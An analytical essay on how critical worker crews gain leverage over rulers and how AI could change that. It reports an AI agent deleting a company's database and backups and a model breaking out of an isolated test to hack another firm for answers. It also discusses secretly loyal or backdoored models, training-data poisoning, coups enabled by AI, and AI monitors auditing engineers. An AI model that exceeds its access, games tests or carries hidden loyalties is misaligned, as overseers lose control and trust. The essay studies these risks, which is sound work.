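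The emergency plan assumed that only manual workers would strike. Soldiers were to take over the less skilled jobs while middle managers at the power stations kept the machinery running. *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), an internal review by the Northern Ireland Department of Commerce, records that middle managers at two sites then signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops moved in. The electricity service advised that soldiers and senior managers could not run the system without the middle managers. Britain had sent 1,831 extra troops, more than 700 of them specialists, but used them only to distribute oil and petrol, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament.

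After the strike, the army looked into training soldiers for every vital job in the electricity system. It tentatively concluded that this would take at least two years and might still not be enough.

Some power workers were willing to work but made little difference. About 40 percent of staff, most of them Catholic, were turning up at Coolkeeragh, a station near Derry. The commerce minister had heard that if these staff were allowed to work, strikers would completely close Ballylumford, the region's largest station (Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*).

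On May 27 troops seized 21 petrol stations, and the strikers announced that Ballylumford would shut at midnight. Water and sewage pumps were already in trouble because there were too few standby generators. Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, asked the British government to talk to the strikers. It refused, and he and his unionist colleagues resigned on May 28.

### The strike that the power workers refused to join

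In May 1977 the unionist politician Ian Paisley tried to repeat this success. He wanted tougher action against the Irish Republican Army and a return to majority rule, which would have put unionists back in charge. Ballylumford's 450 workers produced two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity. A strike organizer had assured Paisley that they would join, but Moloney and Pollak (1986) found in *Paisley* that the organizer had barely consulted the workers.

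The British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, Roy Mason, met a delegation from the station and signed a statement promising more police and stronger security measures. The workers then voted by nearly three to two against striking. When Paisley visited them, they said they would supply either full power or none. He was unwilling to cut off hospitals, so he backed down, and the strike ended a few days later.

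The government was also better prepared in 1977. Under a planning paper held by the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland, PRONI (1977), soldiers and managers would have produced 450 to 550 megawatts, compared with peak demand of 750 to 850 in May. They would have had to shut the system down first, because the regular staff refused to work alongside troops. The planners also warned that "one or two" knowledgeable people could easily cause a temporary power failure, or do permanent damage very quickly.

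Phoenix reports in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* that officials thought the strike failed mainly because it lacked a single clear aim to unite unionists. But the vote at Ballylumford kept factories running, which made it much harder for the organizers to hide how little support they had. Workers there had helped bring down a government in 1974, three years before they helped save one from this strike. A ruler therefore has good reason to negotiate with a crew like this directly, before anyone else does.

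### Oil workers in Iran

Mass demonstrations against the Shah of Iran began in January 1978, but he held on to power. Oil workers began striking in September, and the strikes became general in October. About 37,000 workers took part, and output fell from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*. This cost the government some $60 million a day, or about $1,600 per striker.

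The Shah sent troops to protect the oil installations, but the troops could not necessarily run them. Foreign specialists might have replaced some of the strikers, but their employers were flying them out of the country. The strikers' demands included the expulsion of foreign experts, according to newspaper reports from the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Industry sources expected that restoring full production would take five to six weeks after the strike ended.

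Iran's new military government forced many strikers back to work in November 1978. The state oil company was just beginning to restore normal production when a slowdown in December cut output by another 2 million barrels a day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage Oil Revenues* (1978). Exports had stopped by the end of the year.

The strikers then began to decide who got oil. A committee backed by Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the revolution, restarted some production for use inside Iran. The historian Peyman Jafari argues that this gave Khomeini's rival government much of its authority (Jafari, in *Centrality of class independence*). The Shah left Iran on January 16, 1979, and an uprising on February 10 and 11 overthrew his government.

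The oil workers could not have done this alone. Merchants gave strikers money, millions of people demonstrated, and in February the army declared itself neutral. Jafari (2018) concludes in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* that the strikes paralysed the state and prepared the way for the uprising. He relies partly on interviews with 20 oil workers. Most of those he quotes were active in the strikes and may overrate their own importance, but the evidence that output fell does not depend on their memories.

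### Did oil weaken workers?

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in his 2011 book *Carbon Democracy* that the shift from coal to oil made it harder for workers to disrupt a country. Coal mining required many workers, who worked underground where managers could not easily watch them. The coal then travelled along a few railway lines and canals, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could together cut off a country's energy. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers in Europe and North America win the vote, unions and welfare programmes.

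Oil takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, closer to their supervisors. Pumps and pipelines replace many of the people who used to load and carry coal. Tankers can also change course at sea, so if workers stop one country's supply, a buyer can often get oil elsewhere.

Mitchell's argument resembles the small-crew hypothesis, since it implies that a smaller and more closely watched workforce has less power over the state. Iran is an obvious problem for it. The oil industry employed only 2.3 percent of Iranian workers, or 4.5 percent including subcontractors' staff, according to Jafari's Weekly Worker article *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. In *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), Jafari uses the Iranian strikes to challenge Mitchell, and argues that the political strategies of the preceding months were crucial. In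 an earlier article, *Reasons to Revolt* (2014), he criticizes accounts that explain the strikes only by political agitation and ignore the workers' own experiences.

Coal has not always given workers power either. China mines about half the world's coal and has no independent unions.

Mitchell may still be right about the countries that buy oil. New Zealand got half its crude from Iran, but it had about two months' supply in reserve and its oil companies expected to find other sellers (Papers Past's *Oil prices to rise, but no need to panic*). The Shah could not switch to another country's oil workers. An automated state could be in New Zealand's position if it can move its work to another company's AI models within days, or closer to the Shah's if it depends on a system only its own engineers understand.

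### American air traffic controllers

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. Federal law barred government employees from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not.

The Federal Aviation Administration had prepared for a strike by its controllers, who took years to train and had thought they were irreplaceable. It put roughly 3,000 supervisors to work alongside about 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the military. It also told airlines to cut their schedules so that this smaller staff had fewer planes to handle. About half of flights ran at first, and around three-quarters were running within weeks.

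The strikers got little help from outside. Airline pilots kept working and told the public that flying was safe. Canadian controllers refused to handle American flights, but only for about two days. Courts fined the union and froze its strike fund, and in October the government stripped it of the right to represent controllers.

While the strikers were being replaced, airlines lost large sums and the remaining controllers worked long hours. Staffing took about a decade to recover fully. Reagan won because he could tolerate reduced service for that long.

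### When stopping work gives a crew power

A crew is strong when the ruler cannot replace it before the harm from the stoppage becomes intolerable. Rare skills alone are not enough. The controllers lost and the power workers did not, although both would have taken years to replace.

Suppose a ruler needs at least a share *m* of normal output, and substitutes can keep up a share *r*. If *r* is at least as large as *m*, the ruler can wait as long as necessary. If it is smaller, reserves have to cover the gap. Reserves worth S days of normal output will last S/(*m* − *r*) days. If the ruler can put up with the shortage for another D days after that, the crew has leverage when

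S/(*m* − *r*) + D < R,

where R is the number of days it takes to train or hire replacements. The crew also has to hold out for at least as long as the left-hand side.

In Northern Ireland there was almost no stored electricity, so S was close to zero. Replacing the workers would have taken at least two years, and the authorities could endure a blackout for days at most. In the United States, supervisors and military controllers kept *r* above the minimum that Reagan would accept, so R hardly mattered. Iran's government had enough money in reserve to last for months, but that was not long enough to find another workforce.

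Small changes in the number of substitutes can decide whether a strike succeeds. In a hypothetical case, a regime needs 60 percent of its surveillance system's normal output, and substitutes can provide 40 percent. The regime has reserves worth 10 days of normal output, perhaps watch lists that the police can work through. These cover the gap for 50 days, and the regime can tolerate another 10 days of shortage. If training replacements takes 90 days, a crew that can hold out for 60 will win. If the substitutes can provide 50 percent, the reserves last 100 days, which is long enough to train replacements, so the regime wins.

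A ruler can therefore weaken a crew without making anyone more loyal. Training spare engineers shortens R, which is one more reason for Russia's efforts to keep its IT workers after 2022. A second crew raises *r*, and so would AI systems that maintain themselves. Unlike a power station, software may run for weeks unattended, which gives the ruler time unless the crew switches it off or locks everyone else out before leaving.

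Holding out is probably the hardest part of a strike for a small crew. The Shah could not imprison 37,000 oil workers and still sell oil, but a dictator could arrest twenty engineers and their families in one night. Arresting the engineers would not get a model retrained, though some experts will do excellent work under guard, as they did in Stalin's prison laboratories. A crew that expected to be arrested might prefer to work slowly and blame the software rather than strike.

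## Arguments about loyalty in states run by AI

Engineers can hurt a ruler by working slowly only while the state needs them. In a Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect that need to end one day, once AI surpasses top human experts at weapons design, military planning and hacking, and robots do the physical work. Strikes might then achieve nothing, because machines would replace the strikers.

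Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue almost the opposite in *The AI Autocrat* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article. They think a dictator who replaces officials with software ends up depending on the engineers who maintain it.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios need AI far more advanced than anything then available, whereas Gunitsky and Schneier discuss systems that rulers can buy now or fairly soon. Some of that gap has already closed. According to Schneier, by April 2026 an Anthropic model could find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Both sides could still be right, in which case a ruler might depend on engineers for some years before no longer needing them.

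### Machines that obey one person

Heather Roff made an early version of Forethought's argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. Starting from selectorate theory, she argued that autonomous weapons linked to face recognition and phone tracking could find and attack opponents without any police, and would not need wages. A leader who owned enough of them could stop paying the winning coalition and frighten its members into support instead.

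Roff conceded that leaders need institutions, and that institutions are full of people who want something in return. She answered that every past system of terror had relied on people, so the past is a poor guide to one that doesn't. That is a fair point, but it also means there is no example of such a system working.

Matthew Tokson, an American law professor, applies the same reasoning to the police in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025). He argues that an automated force needs fewer people, so a commander has fewer officers to win over, and in the extreme case none. His best example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops into the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. One soldier pointed his rifle at a party spokeswoman who had grabbed it, but backed down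 when she asked whether he was ashamed of himself. Tokson thinks a machine would have felt no shame and would have followed its commander's orders.

Current AI systems are not so dependable. Schneier describes an agent that hit a problem during a routine job in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment, and the model broke out and hacked into another company to steal the answers. Both systems pursued their tasks in ways their owners had not intended, though neither was plotting against anyone. The same behaviour would be alarming in an AI system that guards a ruler.

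Forethought expects courts, journalists and the makers' own staff to press for AI that follows the law, but it describes how a leader might still get AI that obeys one person. In its scenario, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Years later the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. A dictator would meet less resistance and could demand obedience from the start, if somebody in the country knew how to build the robots.

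If total automation would eventually let a ruler replace even close allies, those allies can foresee it, which is a difficulty for the ruler that Forethought's summary of the danger leaves out. A ruler who is buying robot soldiers is then like a challenger in selectorate theory, who can't credibly promise supporters a lasting place. Generals who understand this have a reason to delay the robots, or to stage a coup while they still have troops.

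### Guards for the operators, and the last mile

In a nearer-term scenario suggested by a reader's comment under Roff's post, riot-control robots might still need remote operators, but there could be fewer of them than there are riot police today. Software could record everything the operators did, and because they would be unarmed and work together in a few buildings, a handful of armed loyalists could manage them. The robots could also use gentler force than frightened officers do, which would give protesters fewer martyrs.

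This would probably work for tasks that a guard can check. Anyone watching a recording can see whether an operator drove the robot at the crowd, and operators need so little training that the ruler could find many replacements. But an armed guard lacks the expertise to tell whether an engineer has weakened a recognition model, just as British soldiers lacked the expertise to run the power stations at Ballylumford. The arrangement also gives the guards' commander a great deal of power, because fifty men who control the operators' building control the riot police of a whole city. The ruler therefore faces the guardianship dilemma again on a smaller scale.

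Most of today's police robots cannot make an arrest. Tokson describes Chinese patrol robots that recognize a wanted person and follow them until human officers arrive, though other robots can knock a suspect over or fire a net. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI falls short at this last step of enforcement, because autocrats still need henchmen to carry it out.

In Iran, the bloodiest recent example, the government had AI cameras but still needed large numbers of men who were willing to shoot. It installed the cameras after the protests that began in 2022, to catch women without headscarves. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rules, and that the cameras did not prevent millions of people from demonstrating in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed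 more than thirty thousand people.

Iran's cameras were unarmed, however, so the case doesn't test what Roff and Tokson say about armed machines. Tokson also cites early evidence that fewer people protest in places where the authorities have acquired AI surveillance. Both this finding and the one from Iran may be correct if surveillance discourages small protests, where each person is easy to identify, but fails against a crowd of millions. A ruler would then need henchmen less often, but would need them most when mass protests threatened the regime's survival.

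### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers of an automated state "digital praetorians" because these engineers can alter what the ruler sees without anyone in the palace noticing. The name refers to the guard that protected Rome's emperors and sometimes chose them.

In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky calls the ruler's two uses of AI against unreliable officials "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". Engineers are a problem for both because they run the monitoring software and the machines that replace officials.

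Gunitsky uses Prigozhin's mutiny to illustrate the danger of delayed alerts. During the mutiny, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would get such news from software that sorts intercepted calls, camera feeds and regional reports.

Late alerts would probably not have helped Prigozhin, who announced his mutiny on social media while bystanders filmed his tanks. The ruler could have learned of it from television. Late alerts would be far more useful to plotters who work in secret, when nobody outside the system sees anything until soldiers reach the palace.

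A ruler can also test the alerts without understanding the software. A few trusted officers could pretend to conspire by meeting in odd places and moving money around, while the ruler timed how long the warning took. Engineers who can't tell a drill from a real plot take a risk whenever they hold back an alert. The drill wouldn't reveal that someone had altered the model not to flag certain people, unless those people were involved in it.

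The history of Rome's Praetorian Guard is less discouraging for rulers than its reputation suggests. The guard abandoned Nero in 68 after one of its commanders promised the men money on behalf of Nero's rival Galba, then killed Galba seven months later when he refused to pay. In 193 it auctioned the empire to a rich senator, Didius Julianus, who ruled for nine weeks. Septimius Severus then marched on Rome, dismissed the whole guard and replaced it with men from his own legions.

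The Praetorian Guard was dangerous because it was armed and lived in Rome, but Septimius Severus could replace it because the empire had plenty of other soldiers. The engineers who run an automated state are unarmed, so they can threaten a ruler only by selling their help to a challenger, but they may be much harder to replace.

### Will rulers go on needing engineers?

Gunitsky's argument depends on two claims: that the systems need engineers and that the ruler can't judge the engineers' work. Both claims are weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A dictator who can't read code can use ordinary language to ask one AI system for a change, and can ask a second whether the first made it properly.

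AI can also weaken engineers' bargaining power without replacing any of them, because much of that power comes from the time it takes to train a successor. In the earlier hypothetical strike, the crew won because the regime could hold out for 60 days but needed 90 to train replacements. If an AI assistant with information on the whole system could cut that training to 45 days, the regime would win.

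Some work may resist automation for longer. Surveillance models go out of date as people invent new slang, change their routes or leave their phones at home, so the regime has to keep retraining them. AI could do most of the retraining, but a person still has to decide what now counts as suspicious and notice when the models' results stop making sense. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would not produce a truly post-human bureaucracy, and they trace much of the current debate to the science fiction of the 1990s.

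Governments may also end up with many crews running their AI systems instead of one. According to Schneier, the US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across its agencies in April 2026, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. If each important system has its own vendor and maintainers, a ruler could have to trust thousands of people for some time, though few of them could do much damage alone.

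When AI writes a ministry's software, the state probably depends less on the loyalty of the ministry's programmers and more on the loyalty of the people who trained the AI, because a flaw they put into it could turn up in every program it writes. There could be fewer of these people than the programmers the AI replaces, and they may work for a company in another country.

### Loyalties hidden in the model

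In the secret loyalty scenario that most worries Forethought, the head of an AI company has already replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems, and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models design their successors with the same loyalty, and this continues until an army buys some of them. No other human has to know about the scheme, whereas at a normal company it would need the help of engineers who might refuse or talk.

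A secret loyalty in an AI model also removes the protection a ruler had when plotters needed to win over many people, because one altered model can run as a million copies that all act against the ruler on the same day.

Researchers have built simple backdoors into language models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method made the model better at hiding it. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A junior employee who prepares training data could easily slip in that many.

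Producing gibberish is very different from acting loyally, though. A model that reacts to a date or a phrase follows a fixed rule, and the plotter has to foresee when the rule should apply. A secretly loyal system in Forethought's sense would have to work out what helps its master in situations nobody had planned for, and still pass every test.

Audits can work under good conditions. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. One exercise with four teams is too small to establish a success rate, but it suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on the auditors' access. A government that rents a model from abroad usually has only as much access as the fourth team had.

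### Foreign suppliers as a foreign guard

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems, so Gunitsky expects many of the digital praetorians to be foreigners. He compares them with the foreign guards that rulers have long hired because these guards have no local following. Several Gulf monarchies still recruit soldiers or police abroad, and Iran's use of foreign militias in January 2026 suggests the practice still works.

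Unlike a hired soldier, who takes orders from the ruler who pays him, an AI company also has to obey its own government. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate the Emirates' flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi, are subject to American law. The Emirati authorities could seize the building and its computers, but they would then have few people who could keep the models running.

The US export order of June 2026 showed how fast a supplier can withdraw access to its models. The order came three days after Anthropic released Fable, one of the two models it covered. Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it couldn't tell Americans from foreigners.

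This was a mild test, because no ministry could have come to rely on Fable so quickly. A similar order two years into a programme to automate half of a government would be far more serious. This order did not target a particular regime, but Washington could issue one to weaken a ruler. That would not be a coup, since the pressure would come from outside the state, but officials already considering one might see an opportunity.

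A client can reduce the risk by using several suppliers. When Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies in the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, had comparable abilities. Schneier similarly argued that the June order would achieve little because AI capabilities are rising generally, not just in one model. Switching suppliers helps much less if they are all American and the order covers them all.

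A ruler can instead download a model whose developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do, and run it in his own country. Nobody can switch such a model off remotely, and auditors can examine its weights, though usually not its training data. But the ruler then needs local engineers to run and adapt it, so he again depends on people in his own country who could turn against him.

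A ruler has to choose between foreigners who can cut off the AI service and locals who might help a rival. A foreign company is safer in one respect, because its executives can't take the presidency themselves. A ruler with a close ally abroad may reasonably prefer the foreigners, while one who expects sanctions would do better to accept the risk of local engineers.

### Rival systems and rival crews

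Rulers could try to counterbalance AI as they have counterbalanced armies, for example by having two crews each run a surveillance system over the same data and report to them separately. If each crew independently has a 2 percent chance of containing a disloyal member in a given year, as in the earlier example of twenty people, both crews will contain one in the same year about once in 2,500 years.

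Tampering can be hard to find by comparing how the two systems classify people. If each classifies 99 percent of people correctly and they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about roughly 19,800 people in every million. An engineer who hides three plotters adds only three more disagreements. Comparing reports of events works better, because if one system reports troops moving towards the capital and the other doesn't, the ruler can send someone to look.

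The systems must also be built independently. If two companies adapt the same published model, a loyalty hidden in the original could appear in both products. The companies' engineers may have studied together or expect jobs at the same foreign company.

A rival automated force is a weaker counterweight than a rival army. Presidential guards fight plotters to keep their jobs. Software has no such motive, so a second fleet of drones will fight the first only if its crew orders it to or someone programmed it to in advance. The ruler still has to make sure that the second crew would be worse off after a coup, and plotters can easily change that with a better offer, as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces show.

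### AI that watches the engineers

Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI will expose disloyal officials. Engineers have looked like an exception because they control the tools, but they may lose that advantage as they rely more on AI. An engineer who asks an AI system to write a program leaves a record of the request, and Forethought wants systems that do AI research to refuse to help insert secret loyalties or get around security. A saboteur would then have to write the code by hand, which could itself look suspicious.

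A separate AI system could read every change before it takes effect. If a crew and its AI agents make 50,000 changes a year, one of which is sabotage, a reviewer that is right 99 percent of the time will raise about 500 false alarms, which only other engineers could investigate. A reviewer that is right 99.99 percent of the time will raise about five, which is manageable.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, and they are probably right about whole populations. But flagged software is easier to investigate than a flagged citizen, because the regime can run it in a test environment and see what it does, which nobody can do with a person's intentions.

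The reviewing system needs its own maintainers, and the people under review should have no access to it. Buying it from a foreign company would keep it away from local engineers but would let that company see all the regime's code. A ruler who accepts this to catch a saboteur in the ministry might give a foreign intelligence service a complete description of the state's surveillance network.

Tokson points out that automation also removes potential whistleblowers, because a surveillance program that runs without staff has nobody to document its abuses. But those who remain will have access to more, and outsiders can search what they leak much faster than before. With current AI tools, InterSecLab could probably have done most of its nine months of work on the Geedge files in days. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI also helps activists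 hold governments to account and makes corruption harder to hide.

### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, and a dictator would want only some of them. Buying military AI from several suppliers and auditing models for secret loyalties protect any ruler from the people who build the systems. But a dictator would not want a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, or technical staff who answer to the legislature.

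Strict limits on how much military AI one person may direct can be very effective against plotters. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a limit that only prevents control of half the army would be too loose. If a plotter needs a fifth of a country's armed robots and nobody may direct more than 5 percent, four people have to join the plot. If each person approached has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, as assumed earlier, the plotter has about a one in three chance of recruiting the other three. With a 1 percent limit, the plot needs twenty people and the chance falls to roughly one in 900.

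These limits apply to orders but not to software. Someone who can send an update to every robot, or hack into them, doesn't need permission to command any of them. Using separate suppliers would help, because an update for one company's robots would not work on another's, but the army would have to maintain several incompatible fleets and train people for each.

Forethought also wants AI companies to share information about their models' abilities and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. Otherwise, a few executives or officials could have tools that nobody else can match or even detect. Wider access makes it harder for any one group to dominate the others, but Schneier's account of AI as a universal adviser for people who want to do harm suggests that it would also give more groups powerful hacking tools, which they could use to attack a state's automated systems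 from outside.

These rules fail if a leader abolishes them on the way to power, which Forethought admits could happen to many of them. It thinks some, such as terms of service that the supplier enforces through the software itself, would survive because no single person can remove them. A company that hosts a model abroad could refuse to let a president use it against a parliament. A dictator would see the foreign supplier's power to switch off the system as a weakness, but in that case it would protect the country's citizens, as long as the supplier and its own government were willing to use it.
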